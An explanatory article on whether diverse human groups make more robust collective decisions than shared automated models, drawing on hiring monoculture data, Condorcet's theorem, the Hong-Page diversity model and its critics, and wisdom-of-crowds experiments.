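# Whether human diversity and participation make collective decisions more robust than automated ones

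## What is being compared, and what robust means

Collective decisions are choices that several people or institutions make, together or in parallel, such as whom to hire, whom to lend to, and which patients to treat first. Computer models now make or shape many of these decisions. A common view is that decisions by many different people fail less badly than decisions by machines, and that a person should therefore stay involved. This view draws on research into group judgement, political theory and safety engineering. It combines several claims, some of which may be true even if others are false.

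### Five employers and one applicant

Suppose the same well-qualified person applies for jobs at five employers. In one case, each employer's own recruiter reads the application. In the other, all five employers buy the same screening model and act on the same score.

The second version is close to existing practice. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose models scored applicants to 156 employers on how they played a set of online games. The vendor generally trained a separate model for each client, using at least 50 of the client's employees as examples of success. But 42 models served more than one company, and the vendor reused an applicant's game results for any further application within 330 days.

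A hypothetical example shows why the two versions differ. Suppose each of five recruiters wrongly rejects one good applicant in five, independently of the others, and a model shared by all five employers also wrongly rejects one in five. Average accuracy is the same, and a good applicant who applies for all five jobs can expect one wrongful rejection either way. But all five recruiters reject the same good applicant only about once in 3,000 cases, while the shared model rejects a good applicant from either none of the jobs or all five, and from all five one time in five. If the model improved until it erred only one time in ten, it would make half as many mistakes as any one recruiter, but it would still shut a good applicant out of all five jobs about 300 times as often as the recruiters do.

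That arithmetic makes the recruiters look better than they are. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) points out that hiring managers with the same social biases will mistakenly reject similar people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite research in which managers overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a non-native accent. Errors are correlated when several judges tend to make them on the same cases. The stronger the correlation, the more five recruiters resemble one shared model.

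Hedden and Raghavan also ask how much harm is done when all five employers reject someone. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under either arrangement, and a candidate whom every employer ranks second can miss out because each employer has a different favourite. This seems right for jobs, but it is less reassuring for a fraud flag or a refused loan, where no fixed number of people must pass and a shared error can add to the total harm.

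Even average accuracy depends on whether one looks at a single employer or at all of them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same pool. Each firm can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm open to both. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the next name on the same list, including any mistakes, whereas an independent ranking would reassess everyone left. The theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be worth more on average than its second. A firm must also do better when the rival hiring before it uses a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the evaluators, that each firm does best to adopt even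 though its use by both lowers the total quality of the two hires. Raghavan, who co-wrote both papers, now argues together with Hedden that such losses are usually modest, because firms that profit from independent information will seek it out.

A rare severe failure is an uncommon error whose harm outweighs that of many ordinary ones, and it is easy to miss in an average. The pymetrics records contain a milder example of a problem that is hard to see in overall figures. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of White applicants. The ratio of about 0.9 is above the four-fifths level below which US guidance treats a gap as a possible sign of discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues examined positions individually, 10.6% of those they could test fell below that level for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

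The ability to recover from a fault is a separate matter. Once someone finds a fault in the shared model, the vendor can repair it for all five employers at once, and Hedden and Raghavan note that an auditor has only one ranking to inspect. But the fault is harder to find, because nobody hires the people the shared model turns down. If the employers judged separately, one might hire a person the others had turned down and learn that they were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a version of this problem in which 1,000 people in turn chose between two options, each taking whichever had the better record so far. The group failed to identify the better option more often when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own. They call this perhaps the most compelling objection to a single shared model.

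The remaining sense of robustness is resistance to capture, meaning how hard it is for one party to steer all the decisions in its favour. Someone who wants all five recruiters to favour certain people must win over each of them, but with the shared model, controlling the vendor is enough. Applicants can try something similar on a small scale by learning what the model rewards, and this helps them more when every employer uses the same model. With separate models, an applicant can still concentrate on one employer's test.

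### Robust in what respect, and against what

A decision process is robust if it keeps working, or fails mildly and recoverably, when conditions change, a part breaks down or someone attacks it. High average accuracy in ordinary conditions does not guarantee robustness.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the European Union's AI Act, separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay steady, from "robustness to what", the disturbances it must withstand. *Degeneracy*, a biology paper on evolved systems, similarly holds that robustness has meaning only for a specified function under specified conditions. For the five employers, the function might be that a good applicant gets at least one interview. The disturbance might be a recruiter's illness, a sudden change in who applies, or a leaked list of the traits that earn a high score, and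 robustness to each has to be assessed separately.

Tamponi and colleagues distinguish natural disturbances, which arise on their own, from adversarial ones, which someone designs to cause a wrong result. The illness is the first kind and the leaked list is the second. *Guiding the Self-Organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* explains that the Internet withstands natural disturbances well because only a few of its nodes have many connections, so a random breakdown will probably hit an unimportant one. An attacker, however, can target the well-connected nodes, or hubs. A vendor that screens for 156 employers is a hub in this sense.

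One technical standard, as summarised by Tamponi and colleagues, describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which is probably more than any system can do. *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* describes optimised systems as "robust yet fragile" because they withstand common disturbances but remain sensitive to particular others. Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found in *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* that networks with linear dynamics cannot maximise both robustness and performance at once. A hiring market is not a network of that type, so the result is only a caution there. A human process with lower average accuracy may be more robust in exchange, or it may just be worse, and its average accuracy does not show which.

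Woods (2015), a systems engineer, lists robustness as one of four things people mean by resilience. Two others are rebound, the return to normal after damage, and graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch when a surprise exceeds the system's normal limits. The opposite of graceful extensibility is brittleness, a sudden collapse at those limits. Woods (2018) writes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that systems are generally more brittle than the people in charge realise, and that staff in many roles make up for this by anticipating trouble and filling gaps. They can do so only until saturation, when present demands use up all capacity to respond. Each position in the pymetrics records drew 2,404 applications on average, so recruiters who tried to read them all would quickly reach saturation.

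### Three claims inside one view

The diversity claim is that different people make different mistakes, so their errors partly cancel or at least fall on different cases. Dong and Yakura (2026) make this claim about creative work in a preprint, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*. Hedden and Raghavan are among those who doubt it, arguing that people share biases and that one model can in principle pool what many separate judges know.

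Cognitive diversity is difference in what people know, how they model a problem and how they search for answers. Demographic diversity is difference in traits such as age, sex, ethnicity and nationality. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, call it surface-level diversity because others can readily observe it. It does not guarantee cognitive diversity. For example, five recruiters from five countries who all took the same training course may read a CV identically. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, borrow a further distinction from ecology, between functional and response diversity. Functional diversity widens what a group can do. Response diversity means that members doing the same job react differently to the same disturbance, and only this kind makes a spare member useful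 when another fails.

The opposite condition is monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike, even if the models have different brand names. The word comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy the harvest of a region that grows only one crop. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) extends the term to shared data, and gives the example of healthcare algorithms that draw disproportionately on data from a few large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York.

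The participation claim is that institutions which need people's cooperation are harder to misdirect. Participation means people's part in making, carrying out or contesting a decision, including the power to refuse. The sixteenth-century French magistrate Étienne de La Boétie argued that a tyrant falls once his subjects stop serving him. Woods gives some reason for doubt, since he describes organisations in which each group works hard at its own task and together they defeat a goal they all accept. A recruiter whose employer orders her to reject everyone over fifty can refuse, complain or quietly ignore the order. She can do the same with an order to stop discriminating, so the power to refuse protects an institution only to the extent that people use it against bad instructions.

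The oversight claim is that a human reviewer, who approves, changes or stops a machine's decisions, catches the machine's errors. European lawmakers relied on this claim when they required human oversight of high-risk systems in Article 14 of the AI Act, alongside the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15. Doubters point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when contrary evidence is available. Bommasani and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody could review every application by hand at the volumes they observed.

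Three phrases describe where the reviewer stands:

- With a human in the loop, the machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it.
- With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and may intervene.
- With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and no person is in a position to stop it.

A reviewer overrides the machine by replacing its decision with a different one. Real arrangements do not always fit one label. Employers who used pymetrics made the hiring decisions themselves, as a human in the loop would, but the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider those further. A reviewer at that stage can reject a poor candidate whom the model let through, but has almost no chance of rescuing a good one whom it screened out. Review is even harder when the system is opaque, meaning that reviewers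 cannot see or check the reasons for its decisions.

### Fair comparisons

Whether people or machines decide more robustly depends heavily on which people and which machines. Six arrangements come up repeatedly.

| Who decides | In the hiring case | A fair opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One person | One recruiter reads the application | One model with the same information |
| A group of people | Five recruiters judge separately, or meet and discuss | Several models, or one model that pools as much information |
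| One model | All five employers use one score | One capable person, or a group if a group is the real alternative |
| Several models | Each employer uses a different model | A group of people of similar size |
| A mixed group | Separate judgements by recruiters and models go into one answer | The best all-human group and the best all-model group |
| A model with a reviewer | A recruiter approves or changes each recommendation | The model alone, and the recruiter alone |

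Many arguments leave out the last column. For example, someone might conclude that people beat machines because a panel of experienced recruiters outperformed an old keyword filter. Comparing a strong current model with one recruiter at the end of a long day can lead to the opposite conclusion. Both comparisons change the kind of judge and, at the same time, either the number or the quality of the judges.

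The same data can support opposite conclusions about a way of making decisions, depending on what it is compared with. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

The amount of information behind a decision matters as much as the number of decision-makers. In another simulation by Hedden and Raghavan, firms hired from 1,000 candidates whose true quality they could only estimate with some random error. Firms with separate estimates chose better people than firms that all used one equally noisy estimate. But when the separate estimates were averaged into one score for every firm to use, the firms did slightly better still, so most of the advantage had come from the extra estimates. Hedden and Raghavan concede that it is uncertain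 whether anyone would pay to collect and combine the estimates in practice.

Groups of people also differ in how much their members interact. Cui and Yasseri separate the wisdom of crowds, which combines independent judgements with little contact between the judges, from collective intelligence, which comes from people working together. Comparing a machine with five recruiters who never speak is therefore different from comparing it with a five-person hiring committee. For automated decisions that combine several models, Tieman and Markou observe that a second model's vote adds only nominal redundancy if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

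### What each kind of evidence can prove

A theorem shows what follows from its assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold in practice. Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes because the experimenter decides who joins which group, though they usually involve volunteers and low stakes. Field studies involve real stakes, but their causes are hard to separate. Measurements of AI models can be very exact, but they go out of date as developers replace the models. Official records include only the real outcomes that somebody wrote down. History and case reports cover disasters that no experimenter could stage, and they show that something can happen without showing how often it does.

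Research on hiring shows how limited each kind of evidence can be. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a study of one employer cannot show whether rejection there predicts rejection elsewhere. Correspondence studies, in which researchers send invented applications to many firms, do not reveal how each firm decided. Audits of a model outside its normal use miss what happens to real applicants. The pymetrics records avoid all three problems, and they show that rejections fell on the same people more often than chance would predict. But they do not show whether those people would have done the jobs well, so the shared rejections may or may not be shared errors.

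Rare severe failures are the hardest to study by any of these methods. An experiment with 300 decisions will miss a failure that occurs once in 3,000 cases about nine times in ten, so two processes that differ only in such failures will usually look equally good.

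## What the theorems on group judgement prove

Much of the case that diversity makes collective decisions more robust rests on mathematical theorems. The dispute is mostly about what the theorems assume and whether real groups meet those assumptions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and politician, published the oldest of these results in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing the right one. It also assumes that the votes are independent, which means that one voter's mistake gives no clue to whether another voter has made it too. Under these assumptions, the majority in any odd-sized group of three or more is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group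 grows.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in another 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With eleven such voters, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. The five recruiters each wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If they settled every case by majority vote, they would wrongly reject about one in seventeen.

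The same arithmetic makes a group of poor judges less reliable as it grows. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, regards Condorcet's theorem as a real insight but warns that if nobody checks the voters' ability, a large group may be almost certain to choose the wrong answer.

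The theorem is about accuracy, and a group can become more accurate as it grows while remaining easy to capture. Suppose an attacker controls two of eleven votes and always casts them for the wrong answer. If the other nine voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 48% of the time. If they are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time. So a vote's resistance to capture depends on the voters' competence as well as their number.

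### The diversity prediction identity

When judges estimate a number, averaging replaces voting. The economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page popularized a result about averages, which they call the Diversity Prediction Theorem. It is an identity, meaning an equation that holds for any numbers.

Call the true value *t*, the average of the guesses *c*, and any one person's guess *s*. That person's error splits into two parts:

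*s* − *t* = (*s* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*)

Now square both sides and average over everyone in the group. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*s* − *c*)(*c* − *t*), but this averages to zero because the guesses above *c* exactly balance the guesses below it. What remains is the average individual squared error on one side, and the variance of the guesses plus the crowd's squared error on the other. Rearranged, this gives:

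crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 80, 100 and 135. Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 0 and 1,225, which average 541.7. The guesses differ from their average by 25, 5 and 30, which gives a variance of 516.7. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error gives 25, the crowd's squared error.

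The identity guarantees that the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, even if the members are not competent or independent. The crowd can still do worse than its best member, who in this example was exactly right.

The identity also cannot show that more diversity helps. If the third person guesses 165 instead of 135, the variance rises from 516.7 to 1,316.7, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 25 to 225. If the first person guesses 65 instead of 80, the variance rises to 816.7 and the crowd's squared error falls to zero. The identity holds in both cases. Changing a guess usually changes both the variance and the average individual error, and the identity does not determine which will change more.

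Romaniega found this mistake in the work of Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. Landemore wrote that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error as much as one more unit of average ability, which is true only if the other quantity stays fixed. Romaniega also quotes a lecture in which Page said that a large collective error requires small diversity. Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, however, correctly warns against choosing the most diverse team regardless of its accuracy.

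Romaniega's correction goes slightly too far. One of the paper's propositions states that more diversity never lowers the crowd's largest possible squared error, which equals the average squared error of its members. But if the true value is 100 and three people who all guessed 120 change their guesses to 90, 100 and 110, their diversity, measured as variance, rises from zero while their average squared error falls from 400 to about 67. A large enough increase in variance must still raise the average squared error, because the variance can never exceed it.

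### When judges share their errors

Averaging works best when the judges' errors are unrelated. Let *r* be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Suppose there are *n* judges whose errors each have variance *v*. The variance of their averaged error is then *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent judges it would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

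*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Ten judges with *r* = 0.1 are equivalent to about 5.3 independent judges, and ten with *r* = 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4. Adding more judges soon stops helping, because the effective number never exceeds 1/*r*. With *r* = 0.68, even an unlimited crowd is equivalent to less than 1.5 independent judges. No theorem gives the value of *r* for people who have heard one another's opinions, or for a set of AI models, so researchers have to measure it.

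The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every judge overestimates every quantity by 20, their average is also 20 too high, but this does not affect *r*, which depends only on how errors vary from case to case.

Judges who never meet can still make the same errors, because some cases mislead everyone. Suppose eleven voters are each right 70% of the time on four fifths of cases and 20% of the time on the remaining, harder fifth. Each is still right 60% of the time overall, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.17. The majority is right about 74% of the time, close to the 75% for independent voters. Yet all eleven are wrong together about once in 58 cases, compared with about once in 24,000 for independent voters. On the hard cases, the majority is right only about 1% of the time, far less often than a single voter.

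A modest correlation can therefore make unanimous error about 400 times as common while leaving average accuracy almost unchanged. Unanimous errors are especially dangerous in an institution that relies on dissent to trigger a review. Adding voters does not help either, because the majority can be right at most 80% of the time overall.

### The Hong-Page model

Condorcet's theorem and the identity both describe people who judge separately. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page modelled a group whose members build on one another's work. They reported that a team picked at random from a pool of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals. According to a University of Michigan news release about the paper, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, by diversity they meant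 cognitive diversity, not necessarily demographic diversity.

Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which works as follows:

1. The computer arranges 2,000 points in a circle and gives each a random height up to 100. A point is a possible answer and its height is the answer's quality.
2. Each problem solver is a list of three different jump lengths, such as 4, 12 and 5. With jumps of 1 to 12 allowed, there are 1,320 possible solvers.
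3. A solver starts at some point and looks 4 places ahead. If that point is higher, the solver moves there, and if not, it stays. It then tries 12 places, then 5, then 4 again, and stops when none of its three jumps leads higher.
4. The solver's score is the average height at which it stops, taken over all 2,000 starting points.
5. In a team, one solver searches until it is stuck and the next continues from there. They go round in turn until nobody can improve on the current point.

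*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) reports that in Hong and Page's simulation, random teams of ten averaged 94.53 and teams of the ten top scorers averaged 92.56. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, repeated the simulation with teams of nine on 1,000 landscapes and got averages of 94.82 and 92.53. The advantage was small, but the random team won on 97.6% of the landscapes.

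This is because the top scorers resemble one another. On one of the landscapes that Grim and colleagues list, all nine of the best solvers used the jumps 4 and 12, and the whole team had only five different jumps. Random teams have more jumps to try, and Reijula and Kuorikoski found that in nearly half of cases a random team had all twelve of the jumps available to any solver.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation. It applies when all solvers rank the answers in the same way and none ever moves to a worse answer. Every solver must fail to reach the best answer from at least one starting point, but from any answer short of the best, some solver must be able to move on. One solver must be better on average than any other. There must also be an unlimited supply of copies of each solver, with several copies of the same solver achieving no more than one. Under these conditions,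 there are group sizes for which a random group outperforms a group of the best solvers.

Romaniega gives a small example with four answers and three solvers:

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | moves to B | stays | moves to B |
| B | 0.50 | stays | moves to C | stays |
| C | 0.75 | moves to D | stays | stays |
| D | 1.00 | stays | stays | stays |

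Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But starting from A, it gets only as far as B. Solver 2 can then move from B to C, and solver 1 can finish at D. Together the two always find the best answer, while any number of copies of solver 1 would remain stuck at B.

### Objections and replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem was false as stated, trivial once corrected, and unrelated to the simulation.

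The error concerns ties. If answers B and C are equally good, one solver might move from B to C and another from C to B, and the group would never reach D. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismissed Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and argued that a simple tie-breaking rule would fix this one. Romaniega replies that such a rule would choose B or C but still not lead anyone to D. The mistake is real but easy to repair, because the theorem does hold if, from every answer short of the best, some solver can find a strictly better one.

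A more serious charge is that the theorem is trivial. Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. A random group picked by fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six. The best fifty solvers from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the single best one. Copies add nothing, so the theorem compares all six solvers with the best one, and its conditions already ensure that the six always succeed together while even the best solver sometimes fails alone.

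Hong and Page described the theorem as relevant to a firm choosing between 20 high scorers and 20 randomly selected people from 1,000 applicants. Romaniega points out that the theorem makes no such comparison, because its "best" group contains only one distinct solver. This seems to rule out using the theorem as hiring advice. Kuehn complains that Thompson does not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A simple theorem can help by making assumptions explicit, but it provides no evidence that they hold.

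Romaniega overstates the triviality of the result in one place, claiming that no group in the four-answer example can outperform solver 1 without including it. Solvers 2 and 3 together reach C from A, B or C, and their average is about 0.81, compared with 0.75 for solver 1. Two weaker solvers with different gaps can therefore beat a stronger one, even without copies of any solver.

Hong and Page's simulation avoids the problem of copies because its teams of the best solvers contain different solvers. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve algorithms. When she built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, those teams did worse than the median random team. Kuehn, otherwise hostile to her critique, considered her discussion of randomness valuable.

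In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Daniel Singer argued that diversity was the explanation and that Thompson's test had measured it badly. The test compared two lists position by position, so the lists 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 counted as completely different even though they contain the same jumps. Singer, Grim and their colleagues instead built teams to include as many different jumps as possible, without random selection, and these teams clearly beat the random ones. That is good evidence that variety produces the advantage, at least inside the model.

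But solvers in this model can have little general ability. Because the heights are random, a solver that does well on one landscape is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that such a solver is lucky rather than expert. They therefore made smoother landscapes by setting random heights only at scattered points and joining them with straight lines, so that neighbouring answers had similar values. Once the random points were more than about four places apart on average, teams of the best solvers outperformed random teams. At an average spacing of six, they scored 0.760 against 0.756, a tiny but consistent difference. On these landscapes performance also carried over from one problem to another, as real expertise should.

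Other changes favoured diversity again. With an average spacing of eight, random teams again outperformed teams of the best performers when the allowed jumps ran up to 24 instead of 12. They also gained when all members searched at once and the group adopted the best result, although Hong and Page had reported that this made no difference. Random selection worked better for larger teams, and choosing the best performers worked better for smaller ones. Teams that combined random members with top performers often did better than either type.

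Reijula and Kuorikoski added to the random landscape a rising series of steps that solvers with the right jumps could climb. Teams of the best solvers generally beat diverse teams, except when teams were large and the steps needed many different jumps. In an earlier version of Hong and Page's model, where each answer is a string of yes-or-no choices, the two kinds of team performed about equally when the starting point and order of search varied. The simulations therefore support the claim that diversity can beat ability, but not that it usually does.

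Romaniega also proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. It compares a less varied group, whose members never make an answer worse, with a highly varied group in which one member makes one particular answer worse. If one member undoes another's change, the group stops in disagreement. The less varied group always finds the best answer, while the highly varied group sometimes stops without finding it. This theorem follows from its assumptions as directly as Hong and Page's result follows from theirs, and Romaniega does not present it as evidence about society. But it shows how much Hong and Page's conclusion depends on the assumption that no member ever makes an answer worse.

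### Landemore's argument for democracy

The dispute matters outside mathematics because people have used these results to defend institutions. Holman, Berger and colleagues note in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) that theorists have typically taken the Hong-Page result to favour democracy over epistocracy (government by experts). Landemore has developed this argument most fully.

Her model of democracy combines open discussion among equals with majority voting. Citing Hong and Page, she argues that cognitive diversity matters more to a group's success than the average ability of its members. She also argues that nobody can know in advance whose way of thinking a future political problem will require, so the easiest way to secure enough diversity is to include everyone. She concludes that democracy will tend to reach better decisions than rule by a few, and she recommends more use of simple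 majority voting and random selection of representatives.

The theorem cannot support the comparison between ordinary people and experts, because it assumes that any number of experts working together achieve no more than one expert alone. Real experts can divide up a task and correct one another. Landemore has described the theorem as showing that a random group of people who think differently is better than "a bunch of Einsteins", which presents this assumption as a surprising discovery about experts.

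Politics also fails some of the theorem's other conditions. Everyone must agree on which of two outcomes is better, but much political conflict is about that question. The theorem also requires that nobody ever leads the group to a worse answer. Landemore argues that discussion will filter out bad contributions, so an uninformed participant can at most cause delay. That may be true of some discussions, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs its own evidence.

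The theorem also cannot apply to yes-or-no decisions, which *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (Weymark, 2015) examines. With only two answers, some solver must be able to move from the wrong one to the right one. That solver also stays at the right answer when it starts there, so it never fails. But the theorem requires every solver to fail from some starting point. It could therefore apply at most to the stage when people discuss many possible policies. Once they vote on a single proposal, Condorcet's theorem is the relevant one, and it requires voters who are competent and independent. Discussion may make them more competent while also making their errors more alike.

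Landemore replies to some of this criticism by treating her model as a standard for judging real democracies, and she assumes that citizens are at least minimally competent on average. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, also argues that critics are wrong to dismiss the theorem as irrelevant to real democracies. An unrealistic model can help people think about institutions, but it cannot establish that democracies usually decide better than other systems, as Landemore's conclusion requires.

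Her argument from uncertainty does not depend on the theorem, and it is more interesting for robustness. She says a government of experts might do better for a time, but circumstances will change, and eventually it will need the people it excluded. Even if it is unlikely to need them at any given moment, the harm from excluding them could be enormous. Romaniega answers that she offers no proof, and that uncertainty also makes it harder to know which of the included people will lead the group astray.

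The simulations by Grim and colleagues suggest that which side of this disagreement is right depends on whether success on one problem predicts success on the next. If it does, as on the smoother landscapes, choosing people for their past performance has real value; otherwise it gains little and loses variety. Landemore's argument is therefore stronger the less a problem resembles those the experts have faced before.

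Romaniega suggests that the theorems, taken seriously, support giving more weight to knowledgeable voters. The benefit of doing so also depends on whether those voters' errors are independent. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a right majority in about 92% of cases, compared with 75% for eleven independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. But if the eleven better voters always agree with one another, their majority is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the less able group. A government that selected its experts from the same few schools might lose more accuracy from their shared errors than it gained from their competence.

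### Judges that are not human

None of these calculations requires the judges to be people. Condorcet's theorem applies to any voters with the stated accuracy and independence, the diversity prediction identity applies to readings from three thermometers, and the formula for the effective number of judges is the same for ten doctors as for ten computer programs. Thompson stresses that Hong and Page's "problem solvers" are algorithms.

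The assumption that critics find most absurd is that there is an unlimited supply of identical solvers who add nothing to one another. This is false of people but nearly true of software. Thompson observes that ten painters would divide up a house between them, while ten copies of one algorithm would all paint the same wall. Employers who all buy the same screening model have a similar problem, but they could make their decisions more independent by using several models that fail on different applicants. Whether a panel of recruiters would do better than those models depends on how often each recruiter or model is wrong and how much their errors overlap, both of which have to be measured.

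## Laboratory experiments on human groups

Experiments with volunteers can measure how often people are wrong on a given task and how their errors change once they can see or discuss one another's answers, neither of which the theorems determine.

### Pooling judgements without discussion

The best-known data come from a livestock show in Plymouth, where 787 people guessed what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported a median guess of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton’s Forecasting Competition*, corrected some mistakes in the figures and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly.

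Galton thought the result was relevant to democracy because the average competitor probably knew as much about the ox as the average voter knows about most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that most of the competitors were probably butchers, farmers or other people who worked with cattle. According to *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter on Galton's work, he also believed that many of them had such jobs. A single contest cannot show how much of the accuracy came from pooling guesses rather than from the competitors' experience.

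In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used far more data, taking 1,572 teaching cases from an online platform where 2,069 doctors and medical students had each worked alone. They then combined the answers into groups of two to nine people. Each person's first diagnosis earned one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The group's answer was the three diagnoses with the most points, and it counted as right if any of the three was a diagnosis the case's author had intended.

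Individuals, also allowed three diagnoses, were right 62.5% of the time. Pairs were right about 75% of the time, groups of five about 80%, and groups of nine 85.6%. On yes-or-no questions, a majority of nine independent voters, each right 62.5% of the time, would be right only about 78% of the time. The doctors probably did better because a diagnosis can be wrong in many ways, and if mistaken doctors name different diseases, no wrong diagnosis gets many points.

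The pooled answers of two non-specialists were also more accurate than those of specialists on 166 cases in the specialists' own fields (77.7% correct, compared with 66.3%). Groups of nine without any fully qualified senior doctors were right 82.1% of the time, which was not significantly different from the result for all groups of nine.

These were written cases with the important facts already selected, and about four fifths of the participants were still in training. Barnett and colleagues could not tell whether patients would have received better treatment. They also scored all wrong answers alike, so the results don't show whether the most dangerous cases were among the one in seven that groups of nine still missed.

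### Seeing other people's answers

People in institutions seldom make judgments in isolation. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on what happens when people learn one another's answers. The participants were 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. They sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border, five times each. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual answers, or no information about the others' answers. They were paid for accuracy but not for agreeing with one another.

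When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective error did not fall significantly. The estimates also tended to shift so that the true value lay nearer the edge of their range, and sometimes outside it. These students became more confident than those who had not seen other people's answers.

Influence left the crowd's error about the same but reduced the variance, so by the diversity prediction identity the average individual must have become more accurate. A later reanalysis of the data confirmed this. The harm was to anyone relying on the group for advice, because similar estimates look reliable even if all of them are wrong. A manager who receives twelve widely scattered estimates, by contrast, knows to be careful.

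The method of averaging also mattered. Switzerland recorded 9,272 assaults in 2006, but a few enormous guesses raised the ordinary average to 135,051. The geometric mean of the guesses, which reduces the effect of very large numbers, was 6,039. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in only 21.3% of cases, compared with 77.1% for the geometric mean on a logarithmic scale. Showing students the inflated average happened to help slightly, because their typical guesses were too low.

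*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced earlier experimental results with a mathematical model and concluded that influence cannot be called good or bad overall, because its effect depends on how varied and how accurate the crowd is at the start. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that if most people share a bias, learning one another's estimates concentrates their own estimates around the wrong value.

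### Who has the most influence

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, asked whether the pattern of connections between people matters. Becker's doctoral thesis of the same title (2018) describes the experiment in detail. 1,360 people estimated quantities online, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most were in networks of 40, where they answered once alone and then twice more after seeing the average answer of the people connected to them. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones a randomly chosen person had many more than the rest. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

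In the 13 decentralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, much as in Zurich. But the average individual's error fell by 23%, and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The control groups' means did not improve significantly. Becker's explanation is that people who began closer to the truth changed their answers less and so drew the others towards them, even though nobody knew who was right.

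In centralised networks, the group moved towards the central person's guess. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that guess pulled the group towards the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. An attacker would need to persuade only the central person, as with the vendor in the hiring example, although nobody tried to mislead a network in this experiment.

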